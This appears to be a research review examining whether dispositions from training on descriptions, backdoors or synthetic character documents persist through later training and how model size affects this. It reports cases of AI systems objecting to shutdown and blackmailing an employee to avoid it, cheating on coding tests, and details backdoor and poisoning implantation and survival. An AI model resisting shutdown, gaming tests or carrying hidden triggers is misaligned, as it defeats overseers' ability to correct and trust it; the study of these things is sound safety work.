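In their first task, they fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, an assistant model from Meta, on questions about 12 body parts and 12 household objects. The demonstrated answers were refusals starting with "Sorry" for body parts and advice starting with "Sure" for objects. The training data also included statements, in 200 phrasings, about four other body parts and four other objects. According to these statements, assistants should answer questions about two items of each kind and refuse questions about the other two. They then tested the model with a question about an elbow. It might have learned from the examples to refuse all medical questions, and from the statements to answer questions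 about elbows.

The measure of success compares this model with a control trained only on the demonstrations. Meinke and Evans call it the direction-adjusted effect, or DAE:

$$\text{DAE} = s\left(\log\frac{p_M(\text{Sure})}{p_M(\text{Sorry})} - \log\frac{p_D(\text{Sure})}{p_D(\text{Sorry})}\right)$$

Here $p_M$ is a probability from the model trained on both kinds of data, and $p_D$ is a probability from the control. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if the statements tell the assistant to answer and $-1$ if they tell it to refuse, so a positive DAE means that the model moved toward the behavior the statements call for. DAE is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural, and adding 0.7 nats to the log-odds roughly doubles the odds.

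Over 20 runs, the average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. The effect is probably real, but it makes little practical difference. In the control, "Sure" had a median probability of 1% on body parts. Multiplying those odds of 1 to 99 by $e^{0.58} \approx 1.8$ raises the probability to about 1.8%. The paper gives 3%, which would take an effect of about 1.1 nats, but at either probability the model would still refuse nearly every question about body parts.

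### Teacher profiles

The medical task used only one model size. To compare sizes, Meinke and Evans trained GPT-3 and Llama-2 models to write short profiles of teachers from different countries, each starting with the teacher's gender. In the 300 demonstrations, 80% of the teachers from European countries were male and 80% of those from African countries were female. (In half of the experiments, they swapped the genders.) The models learned this pattern and extended it to countries missing from the demonstrations.

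The descriptions concerned six of the missing countries. One description might say, in many phrasings, that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. No demonstration mentions Italy, so this contradicts none of them, but it conflicts with the pattern they show for the rest of Europe. A model following the demonstrations would make about 20% of Italian teachers female, and one following the description would make about 90% female.

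The table gives the average effect for each model. The third column shows how an effect of that size would change a starting probability of 20%.

| Model | Effect in nats | 20% becomes | Effect with supporting descriptions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 0.4 billion | 0.31 | 25% | 0.61 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.18 | 23% | 0.56 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.36 | 26% | 0.50 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 0.52 | 30% | 0.64 |
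| Llama-2, 7 billion | 1.46 | 52% | 1.61 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.99 | 40% | 1.12 |

Going from 20% to 90% would take about 3.6 nats, so the largest GPT-3 model moved about 15% of the way from the demonstrations to the description, and the smaller Llama-2 model about 41%.

Model size made little difference compared with model family. Within GPT-3, a model more than 400 times larger gained 0.21 nats, and within Llama-2, the larger model followed the descriptions less. At about 7 billion parameters, GPT-3 and Llama-2 differed by 1.1 nats. Training settings may account for part of this gap between the families, because the researchers trained the Llama models on their own hardware and GPT-3 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Meinke and Evans conclude that there is no clear scaling trend.

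Even the modest rise within GPT-3 may be noise. The 0.52 for the largest model is an average over eight runs. When the researchers compared that model with a later version, they reported only four runs of the original, which averaged 0.69. The choice of runs alone therefore changed the estimate by 0.17 nats, almost as much as the difference between the smallest and largest models.

The experiments in the last column of the table give another reason for doubt. In these, the researchers added accurate descriptions of the countries that did appear in the demonstrations, as evidence that descriptions are generally reliable. This nearly doubled the effect in the smallest GPT-3 model but raised it only slightly in the largest, and the size trend disappeared. Perhaps larger models are more likely to act on an unsupported description, and small models catch up once the training data includes evidence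 that descriptions are reliable, but this is a guess from a few noisy averages. The same addition did not increase the effect in the medical task, where it was 0.42 nats with the added descriptions and 0.58 without them.

These averages also don't measure conflict alone, because they cover all six described countries. In each run, the descriptions contradicted the demonstrated pattern for one European and one African country and agreed with it for another European and another African country. The remaining two countries were in Asia, which the demonstrations left out. Meinke and Evans plot the conflicting countries separately, and there too the predictions shift toward the descriptions, but the averages that allow a comparison by model size don't separate these countries from the rest.

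In a third task, the largest GPT-3 model wrote weather reports, and the effects were similarly small. The demonstrations got rainier from January to October, and the descriptions stated that November or December was sunny or rainy. The descriptions had an effect of 0.34 nats, but no detectable effect in a variant where sunny and rainy years alternated.

### Matching words or following meaning

Descriptions might change behavior through word association alone. A model that often sees "female" near "Italy" may become more likely to write "female" after "Italy" without having used the meaning of any sentence. Meinke and Evans partly guarded against this by writing half the descriptions as denials, such as the claim that Italy has hardly any male teachers. They also ran a version that replaced "male" and "female" with words such as "men" and "women", so the word the model had to produce never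 appeared in a description.

In that version, the effect in GPT-3 rose with every step in size, from 0.02 nats to 0.13, 0.29 and 0.35. This is the best evidence in the study that size matters. The smallest model lost almost all of the original effect when it could no longer match words, while the largest kept about two thirds. But in Llama-2 the effect was again smaller in the larger model, at 0.37 nats compared with 1.06 in the smaller one, each from only four runs. Adding the supporting descriptions flattened the GPT-3 trend, as it had in the main experiment.

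Other versions required the model to make a small inference. When the researchers trained the models on descriptions of countries and then asked about their capital cities, the effect was about 0.1 nats in the three smaller GPT-3 models and 0.31 in the largest. When they trained on descriptions that mentioned only cities and then asked about the country, the effect was between 0.15 and 0.24 nats at every size.

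Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found a similar difference by a quite separate method. An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if its training data included one more copy of a given text. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used it to search for the pretraining texts that contributed most to particular answers, in models of several sizes, up to 52 billion parameters.

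In one of these answers, an AI assistant objected to being shut down and wrote that it would rather continue existing. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the answer but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One, about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, contained the word "existing". In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential texts shared few words with the answer but had a related theme. They included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

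This suggests that a document about an honest doctor might influence how a larger model responds to a bad business plan, even though the two share few words. In a smaller model, it might matter only when the conversation is about doctors. The method has serious limits. It estimates only small changes around the trained model and would miss larger reorganizations during training. The researchers applied it only to pretrained models and only to some of their parameters, and they could search only part of the training data.

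Greater abstraction doesn't necessarily favor the description, either, since a larger model that draws broader lessons from text may also draw them from demonstrations. A small model trained on flattering replies to business plans might learn to praise business plans, while a large one might learn that it flatters people in general, which would undermine the candor documents far more. Grosse and colleagues' comparison gives no reason to think that abstraction grows faster for descriptions than for demonstrations. In the teacher task, which allows a direct comparison, the balance between the two barely changed with model size.

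### How demonstrations change trust in descriptions

Demonstrations can also teach a model how much to rely on its documents. Berglund and colleagues tested something close to this by training the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included an unsourced description that matched the one from one of the two outlets.

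The researchers then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots. When the unattributed descriptions had always matched TechNews, the model gave the TechNews version 98% of the time. It did so 92% of the time when they had matched in three quarters of cases, and 60% of the time when the two outlets were equally reliable. The model had evidently learned which outlet to rely on and applied this to chatbots for which it had no other evidence.

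If models treat character documents the same way, training on flattery could both teach a model to flatter and give it evidence that the documents are wrong about it. The model might then rely less on their descriptions of its other traits. A larger model could lose more of the implanted character this way if it is better at noticing such mismatches. This is only a possibility, since the experiment used a single model size and asked the model to recall descriptions rather than act on them. Early attempts to extend the experiment to behavior were inconclusive.

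### Descriptions first, behavior later

In both of Meinke and Evans' main tasks, the models trained on descriptions and demonstrations at the same time, so the results measure the relative weight of the two signals in a mixture. In the candor example, the flattery training comes after the candor training, with nothing to refresh the candor. Joint training is more like replay, since the descriptions continue until the end. A description could have a noticeable effect in a mixture but lose it within a few hundred steps of later training, or have a small effect that later training hardly reduces. Measuring relative weight at several model sizes can't show which of these happens, or whether size changes it.

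Training order matters when a model learns from descriptions. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Cook and colleagues compared their two-stage training with a single stage on the same data, mixed. The model trained on the mixture learned less from each program, and approached the two-stage result only when the researchers repeated the code many times.

They also reversed the order, training models first on the code of all the programs and then on worked examples for only some of them. During the second stage, the models became able to run programs they had never seen examples of. The later training brought out something the descriptions had left in the parameters, and RL did this faster than SFT. An implant with no visible effect at the end of document training may therefore still affect the results of later training. But the second stage rewarded running programs correctly, which is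 what the descriptions specified, so it was congruent with the first.

Berglund and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on descriptions and then with RL. The prompt, written in English, asked Pangolin for a film review. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive review, plus 10 points if the reply was in German. A control trained on the same data without the descriptions of Pangolin never learned to get the bonus and ended with an average reward of about 0.95. The model trained with the descriptions was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 steps, and its reward reached 9.16. A description that makes a behavior slightly more likely can therefore have a large effect later if the reward favors that behavior. The experiment didn't test the effect of model size, and the reward again favored the described behavior.

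*Out-of-Context Abduction* found that earlier descriptions of a chatbot's behavior helped GPT-4o, but not the weaker GPT-4o mini, learn that behavior from later examples. The researchers described three fictional chatbots in 300 questions and answers each, including one called Axolotl that uses words beginning with vowels. The researchers then fine-tuned the models in seven rounds on replies that didn't mention Axolotl, raising the share of such words from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. GPT-4o's replies averaged 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while a control without the descriptions needed all seven to reach that level.

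The researchers suggest that only GPT-4o benefited because it has more parameters. That could be right, but the evidence for a trend is weak because the two models differ in much besides size and only one chatbot's behavior was suitable for this test. The control also skipped the description stage instead of training on unrelated text. The question-and-answer data shortened the models' replies, and the researchers don't know how much this affected the results.

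The researchers also asked the models for their names after each round. GPT-4o identified itself as Axolotl more often after the first two rounds than before them, but the rate mostly fell after that. From the sixth round on, it was lower than before the first round, though the model's replies still fitted the description of Axolotl better than the control's did. The researchers mention catastrophic forgetting as a possible cause. If they are right, the model forgot part of what it had learned from the descriptions even though all the later training encouraged the behavior they described.

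## Backdoored models retrained at different sizes

The best-known evidence that larger models better retain what they learned first comes from backdoors. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained backdoored models, which they called "sleeper agents", and then gave them standard safety training. The backdoored behavior lasted longest in the largest models. The backdoor was trained in first and the safety training came afterward, as in the candor example but unlike in the tasks that mixed descriptions with demonstrations.

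*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which repeats the experiment with open Llama models, notes that the Anthropic team compared model sizes only under RL, not under SFT. Later papers tend to omit this. For example, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) cites the result as showing that safety fine-tuning in general works less well on larger models. The difference between RL and SFT matters because a sleeper agent already answers well when the trigger is absent, which leaves RL little to change. SFT on another model's text also changes wording and style, so it could damage a backdoor that RL would leave intact.

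### Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters

The replicators trained five Llama models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. Before the later training, all five did so every time. The replicators then tried to remove the behavior with two kinds of SFT, neither of which targeted the trigger. Helpful SFT paired ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, and pirate SFT paired them with answers in pirate talk. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model didn't become much worse at three tests of general ability.

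In the table, styles A and B are two ways of generating the examples that implanted the backdoor.

| Parameters | Implant | After helpful SFT | After pirate SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Style A | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | Style A, different training algorithm | Not removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | Style B | Not removed | Removed |
| 8 billion | Style A | Not removed | Mostly removed |
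| 8 billion | Style B | Not removed | Not removed |

The first and fourth rows give the closest comparison between sizes. With the same style of implant, helpful SFT mostly removed the backdoor at 70 billion parameters but not at 8 billion. With style B, pirate SFT also worked on the large model and failed on the small one. No method the researchers tried, including SFT that updated all of the parameters, removed the backdoor from the small style B model. At an even higher learning rate, pirate SFT cut the hostile replies to about half, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20%.

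These results suggest the opposite of the 2024 finding. The replicators call them weak evidence that smaller models are more robust to SFT and note that other replications with small models suggest the reverse. They also tested three backdoored models that other people had trained, and helpful SFT removed the backdoor from all three with little downside.

The direction of the effect can't be settled from five models, partly because the two sizes were trained differently. In style B, the large model trained on 181 million tokens of implant data and the small one on 37 million. The amounts in style A were much closer (136 million and 127 million). Ideally they would match, because the replicators found that the amount of implant training affects how well a backdoor lasts. But the mismatch doesn't explain the result, since the model with by far the least implant training was the most resistant.

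The later training also differed. For helpful SFT, the researchers used a learning rate of 0.0005 on the large models and 0.001 on the small ones. Higher rates removed backdoors more effectively in these experiments, which again makes the small models' resistance more surprising. But the same learning rate can affect models of different sizes differently, and smaller models usually tolerate higher rates, so it is hard to tell which models received the stronger training.

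A comparison within one size undermines any claim about scale even more. The first two rows of the table both describe 70-billion-parameter models with a style A implant, and they differ only in the training algorithm. One implant was "mostly removed" and the other was "not removed", which is the same difference that appears between the large and small style A models. With one model per condition, an effect of size would have to be much larger than this to be detectable.

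### Learning rates and returning behavior

The speed of removal depended heavily on the learning rate. Pirate SFT removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as many at 0.0001. If removal depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, cutting the rate to a third would have only tripled the number of steps. The models therefore kept the backdoor through considerably more total adjustment when each adjustment was smaller. The learning rate also mattered in Graldi and colleagues' image networks.

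This sensitivity could create a size trend by itself. Developers commonly use lower learning rates for larger models. A size sweep that followed this custom would retrain the larger models more gently, so their backdoors might last longer. Using one rate for all sizes might instead be too harsh for the largest model. Trying several rates at each size would be more informative, because researchers could then compare how much of the backdoor remains for the same loss of general ability. The replicators used higher rates than normal, which they say did fairly substantial damage to the models' abilities.

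The replicators gave helpful SFT to versions of each 70-billion-parameter model saved at six points in its implant training. In several runs, the backdoor's hostile replies became rare or disappeared and then returned, although the training data had not changed. The training loss sometimes jumped when they returned. High learning rates were not the only cause, and the replicators could not predict or prevent the return. The replies returned much less often under pirate SFT.

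In this run, more of the same training brought the behavior back, whereas the suppressed backdoor in the pirate-speaking model reappeared under a new kind of training, when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again. A researcher who stopped this run at the low point would have reported a successful removal. The two-rate model of forgetting can't describe such a run, because in that model the implant's effect only shrinks.

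Even when backdoors fade steadily, comparing how fast they fade can mislead. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) implanted a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, that made it switch from English to German. They mixed the backdoor examples into the training data in three ways. All three versions of the model switched language almost every time at first, then did so less and less during further pretraining on clean text. Although the versions were the same size and started at nearly the same level, two of their curves crossed: one version lost the backdoor faster than another early on but switched language more often after 3,000 steps. If two models of different sizes produced curves like these, researchers could easily attribute the crossing to size.

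### Later training that contradicts the backdoor

Unlike the helpful and pirate examples, the removal data in a smaller replication, published online as *Sleeper Agents*, included the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* used 1,000 examples to implant a similar backdoor in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The removal data were another 1,000 examples, in which prompts with the trigger got helpful answers. The models gave the hostile reply to at least 95% of triggered prompts after the implant and to less than 1% after a single pass over the removal data.

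The author concludes, with low confidence, that models of this size are too simple to resist removal and that resistance may appear in larger ones. The data can't support that, because all four models ended near zero, leaving no difference between sizes to extrapolate from. Measurements every few dozen examples might have shown which model lost the backdoor first. The removal data also directly contradicted the backdoor, so a much larger model might have lost it just as completely.

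Souly and colleagues implanted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that they describe as large, and then trained it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the language switching to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought it close to zero. The two results can't be used to compare model sizes, because the implants and the training methods differed. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes only a small number of parameters, which would make a backdoor implanted through it easier to remove.

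Retraining can sometimes remove a backdoor without directly contradicting it. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these, the backdoor was almost gone, however many backdoor examples the model had originally seen. Yet the replicators' most persistent backdoor survived all retraining in the same Llama 3.1 model, so something besides size must explain the difference. The most obvious candidate is the original backdoor training, which taught different behaviors with different amounts of data in the two experiments.

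### How readily larger models learn harmful behavior

A backdoor can persist only if the model learns it first. Bowen and colleagues measured this learning in 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful, and scored its behavior from 0 to 1. They then subtracted the model's score before fine-tuning to get the amount of harmful behavior it had learned.

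Bowen and colleagues used three kinds of harmful data: helpful answers to dangerous requests, hostile commentary about a politician, and examples of a sleeper-agent backdoor that made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. For each kind, they estimated how the learned score changed with the logarithm of the number of parameters, adjusting for model family and the share of harmful data.

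| Harmful data | Change per unit of log parameters | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to dangerous requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political hostility | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Sleeper-agent code | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size had no effect. All three estimates are positive, but the one for the sleeper agent could easily be due to chance, and Bowen and colleagues call that result suggestive. The effects are modest. If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters would score about 0.15 higher on the dangerous requests and 0.06 higher on the code.

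Gemma 2, a family of Google models, went against the trend. Its larger versions learned less from the harmful answers and the political commentary than its smaller ones did. Bowen and colleagues corrected for having picked out the strangest of eight noisy families, and still estimated a probability of at least 96% that the reversal was real for both datasets. They suggest that distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, may be responsible. The smallest Gemma 2 model may also have been unusually easy to corrupt, in which case the larger models' results need no special explanation.

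Without Gemma 2, the size trend is statistically significant for the sleeper-agent data too, but excluding a model family because it contradicts the trend is a poor way to establish it. A more cautious reading is that larger models usually learn more from a small amount of harmful data, but how a developer trains a family can reverse this.

Bowen and colleagues combine their result with the 2024 finding and warn that sleeper agents may become easier to implant and harder to remove as models grow. But the trend that suggests easier implanting is the least certain of their three, and the evidence for harder removal comes from a size comparison that covered only RL.

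### Backdoors implanted during pretraining

The fine-tuning studies implant the backdoor after pretraining, through concentrated training. An attacker who can only publish text on the web would instead have to rely on a few documents scattered through the pretraining data. That approach is closer to how Tice and colleagues implanted good behavior.

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and inserted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but they kept the number of inserted documents the same across sizes. At every size, 250 documents were enough to implant the backdoor and 100 were not. The absolute amount of backdoor text evidently mattered much more than its proportion of the training data.

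This result is mainly about uptake, but it also gives a little evidence about retention. The poisoned documents were scattered at random. With 250 of them, the smallest model trained on an average of about 48 million tokens of clean text between documents, and the largest on about a billion. If each token of clean text weakened the backdoor by the same amount at every model size, the largest model should have ended up with a much weaker backdoor, but it didn't. Larger models may learn more from each document or lose less between documents, or clean text may hardly weaken this backdoor at all. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also stopped at the end of pretraining, and Souly and colleagues call the existing evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training inconclusive.

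In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, with implants making up 0.1% of the text. They then post-trained the models, first with SFT and then on pairs of better and worse responses. Three of the four implants still had a measurable effect afterwards. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger, another made it repeat its prompt, and the third made it favor one product or factual claim over another. The fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably persist.

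The difference may come from what the post-training contained. Its safety examples showed the model giving safe answers to harmful requests, which contradicts the fourth implant even if the trigger never appears. Ordinary conversations don't train a model not to repeat its prompt after a strange string. Another possible explanation, offered by Zhang and colleagues, is that their models were too weak to learn such a complicated behavior properly. The trigger still changed the models' replies to harmful requests, often into incoherent text, so post-training had not completely removed the implant's effects.

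Size had no clear effect on three of the four implants. Only the prompt-repeating backdoor seemed to work better in larger models. All five sizes trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 166 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 14 for the largest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this incomplete training may have hidden a pattern across sizes. They also did not systematically measure most implants before post-training, so their results show that an implant survived but not how much of it did.

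A more recent comparison of model sizes, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), found a much stronger trend. Hu, Hu and colleagues pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on the same amount of text, including poisoned text that taught them to issue a harmful computer command when a trigger was present. The models then went through supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of responses, and reinforcement learning, all with clean data. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts after this training.

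| Parameters | Trigger made of ordinary text | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts makes the behavior look more common than it is in a single reply. An average rate of only 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% rate over 32 attempts. Still, the sizes rank in the same order for both triggers, and every model got the same amount of clean text and the same amount of implant data. This makes the experiment a better test of size than most.

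Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but their measurements don't quite show this. With the ordinary-text trigger, the rate for the largest model was 92.0% after SFT and 92.7% at the end of post-training. The later stages changed little at the other sizes too, so the gap between sizes was already there after SFT. Before SFT, the models scored low regardless of what they had learned in pretraining, because they had not yet learned the test's chat format. The larger models may have learned the association better in pretraining, kept more of it during SFT, or been better at applying it in a new format.

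The study also compared descriptions, which state in ordinary prose that the command belongs with the trigger, with demonstrations, which show conversations where an assistant issues it. After post-training, the largest model reached 92.7% with the descriptions and 3.2% with the demonstrations. In Meinke and Evans' experiments, by contrast, descriptions barely shifted the behavior that demonstrations had taught. But there the descriptions conflicted with the demonstrations, whereas clean post-training contains nothing about the trigger. The demonstrations also used chat formats that differed from the one in post-training, so the behavior may have failed to carry over to the new format rather than faded. Hu and colleagues propose that descriptions leave the model with a belief it can apply in any format. This fits the result, but they didn't test it separately.

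### Can a backdoor stand in for a character?

Backdoors are convenient to study because a model without one almost never shows the behavior, so any trace of it that remains after retraining is easy to attribute to the backdoor. A character trait such as candor is harder to measure, because every assistant is candid to some degree. If backdoors and character traits persisted for the same reasons, researchers could use backdoors to learn how model size affects whether a trained character persists.

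The main objection is that ordinary later training rarely contains the trigger. Suppose a company collects user ratings on 10,000 replies, of which 3,000 respond to a flawed plan. If users prefer flattery, the ratings train the model against candor on those 3,000 replies. But if none of the 10,000 prompts contains a backdoor's trigger, the ratings don't train against the backdoor at all, so it can last even if it has no resistance to opposing training.

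Size might protect a backdoor in a way that wouldn't protect candor. In the Qwen2.5 replication, larger models were mostly better at distinguishing the trigger from similar words. A small model that confuses the two will sometimes give the hostile reply to an ordinary prompt, and training on ordinary prompts will then correct it. A large model that distinguishes them precisely will make this mistake less often, so ordinary training will have less to correct. Backdoors would then last longer in larger models even if those models were no better at retaining what they had learned. A general disposition like candor has no special trigger, since the company wants it to show whenever it is relevant.

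One commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, similarly complains that the sleeper-agent results look more like ordinary backdoor research than evidence about a model's goals. The Llama replicators, however, describe the original result as some evidence that a model with an undesirable goal could keep that goal by behaving well during training. Such a model would resemble a backdoored one, with the end of training as its trigger. But this analogy applies to a disposition that the model hides, and a developer who trains a model to be candid wants it to be candid during training too.

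The comparison with backdoors is stronger when the later training is neutral. Candor also depends on circumstances, and a model that practices programming for weeks may never see a business plan. Its candor is then about as inactive as a backdoor, and both could fade through interference with whatever the model is learning. Zhang and colleagues' biased comparisons support this, because they needed no trigger and still lasted through post-training. However, the bias covered only 100 specific pairs, such as two printer brands, that ordinary conversations seldom mention. It was general in that any user could encounter it, but post-training would rarely have contradicted it.

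The pirate experiments also show that later training can remove a backdoor even when the training data doesn't contain the trigger. Helpful SFT taught the Llama models to do roughly what they already did on ordinary prompts, and most backdoors survived it. Pirate SFT changed how the models answered everything, and the replicators suspect that this carried over to prompts with the trigger. Whether a backdoor survived depended on how far the new behavior spread beyond the situations in the training data. If larger models generalize more broadly from later training, they could lose a backdoor sooner, even though their sharper recognition of the trigger would help them keep it.

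Backdoor experiments are therefore more useful for studying wash-out than for predicting what happens when later training rewards the opposite of a character. For that prediction, Bowen and colleagues' dataset of helpful answers to dangerous requests is more relevant than their sleeper agents. All 24 of their models had already been through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse such requests in general, without any trigger. The dataset directly opposed that training. Larger models moved further toward the harmful behavior, which suggests that scale favored the later training.

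This still doesn't measure how much of the earlier disposition survived. The developers' safety training may have differed between sizes, and the score depends on how specific and convincing the answers are as well as on the model's willingness to give them. A larger model could score higher because it knows more about the dangerous subject, even if it refuses just as often as a smaller one. As with Ji and colleagues' result, larger models may also learn anything faster. To check this, Bowen and colleagues suggest testing whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behavior than for harmless behavior.

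## Document-trained dispositions in laboratory pipelines

Experiments that train models on synthetic documents about AI behavior implant dispositions that need no trigger, so they are closer to the candor example than backdoor experiments are. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run such experiments and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether the documents' effect survives RL. The two experiments differ in model size but also in almost everything else, so size may not explain the disagreement.

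### Documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations

Tice and colleagues generated documents in which an AI system faces a choice, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to its own. In one set the system takes the aligned option, the one its developers would want, and in another it takes the misaligned one. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on these documents at different stages. Some trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them, spread over pretraining and midtraining. Others trained on about 500 million, either during midtraining only or in a short extra round right after it.

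All the models then had the same post-training, without RL. Most of the examples were neutral and covered subjects such as chat, mathematics and code. A small share taught the models to respond safely to dangerous or toxic requests, so the post-training slightly supported what the aligned documents taught and slightly opposed what the misaligned ones taught.

The table gives the rate of misaligned choices before and after post-training. The second set of tests included the instruction "You are an AI assistant", which is close to the wording in the first set. The last column shows the retained share, calculated with the formula.

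| Documents | When the model trained on them | Before | After | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 44.7% | 41.0% | – |
| Aligned | Throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 81% |
| Aligned | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% |
| Aligned | Extra round at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | Below zero |
| Misaligned | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 26% |
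| Misaligned | Extra round at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 23% |

Documents introduced late in training changed the models' choices more at first, but a smaller share of that change survived post-training. The model that trained on aligned documents throughout kept the most. This may be because earlier training lasts longer, but it could also be because that model trained on about ten times as many documents.

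When the prompt includes the instruction about being an AI assistant, the late aligned documents also seem to have lasted better than the late misaligned ones, as one would expect if the safety examples opposed only the latter. Without that instruction, the two midtraining-only models switch places, with retained shares of 28% for the aligned documents and 43% for the misaligned ones. The difference is a poor basis for conclusions about what post-training preserves, since a single sentence in the prompt can reverse it.

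Surprisingly, the model that trained on misaligned documents throughout ended up better behaved than the control. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may help post-training target that behavior. Implanting a disposition can therefore change what later training achieves, and can even end up weakening that disposition. Accounts based on a rate of forgetting would not predict this.

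The effect of the aligned documents carried over to questions from an AI safety textbook, for which the researchers had generated no documents. After post-training, misalignment rates on these questions were 9.6% for the model with aligned documents throughout and 38.8% for the control. The effect carried over much less to personality. Before post-training, the documents had lowered the models' scores for traits such as Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences between the models.

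Tice and colleagues then gave the finished models two more kinds of training. One was neutral, using 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models' rates of misaligned choices stayed roughly where post-training had left them. The models showed no sign of moving back toward their behavior at the end of pretraining, though Ji and colleagues' theory of elasticity suggests they might have. This was a mild test, however, because the models had already seen the multiple-choice questions during midtraining.

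The other kind was opposing SFT, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Earlier work had found that such narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This happened in every model here, including the one with the aligned documents. After training on bad financial advice, that model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. No set of pretraining documents gave consistent protection, so the same implant that lasted through a large amount of neutral training made no reliable difference against a small amount of opposing training.

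### A larger test with reasoning training

Frontier laboratories now train their models heavily with RL, which Tice and colleagues left out. OpenAI added RL, using a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Its researchers trained one copy on about 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents and another on the same number of misaligned ones, about 340 million tokens each, with no other text mixed in. They then gave both copies, and a third not trained on the documents, the same neutral reasoning training with SFT and RL.

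Of the three models, the one trained on aligned documents scored best on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions and the one trained on misaligned documents scored worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. The score of the model trained on misaligned documents rose during RL and then fell. If the researchers had stopped partway, they would have concluded that RL was gradually removing the implanted misalignment.

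The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of the seven chat tests. Of the other two, the model with aligned documents behaved better in a scenario that tempts it to blackmail someone, while the model with misaligned documents gave better answers on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The remaining tests had the models act as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, and the three models' average scores on these tests did not differ significantly.

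OpenAI's researchers describe this both as an effect that tends to disappear with reasoning training and as a failure to generalize, which are different explanations. RL may have removed an effect that the documents once had on agent behavior, or the documents may never have had one. If they never had one, the retained share is undefined, as it was for Baines and colleagues' smallest model, and the experiment provides little evidence about retention outside the multiple-choice questions.

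Some results also favor document training. Descriptions of behavior in particular situations still affected answers about similar situations after a full round of reasoning training that did nothing to maintain this effect. In the agent tests, the model with aligned documents did best on two tests that resemble the documents' subjects, one about collusion between AI agents and one about falsifying logs, but worst on a test about checking long documents. The researchers tried only one type of document, and they mention that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

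Their explanation for the similar chat scores matters more for the candor example. Both kinds of document may have made alignment a more prominent topic, so the model learned good behavior faster during RL. If so, part of what survived was familiarity with the subject, not the character the documents described. A company could see its model become more candid after document training and RL, but documents about a flatterer could have led to much the same result.

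### Claude's constitution and stories

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models would take harmful actions when an ethical dilemma made those actions tempting. In the best-known scenario, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which the agent could use to blackmail him. The researchers trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems, then gave them a small amount of SFT in chat format. The blackmail rate was 19% with the best and largest mix of documents, compared with 65% without the documents.

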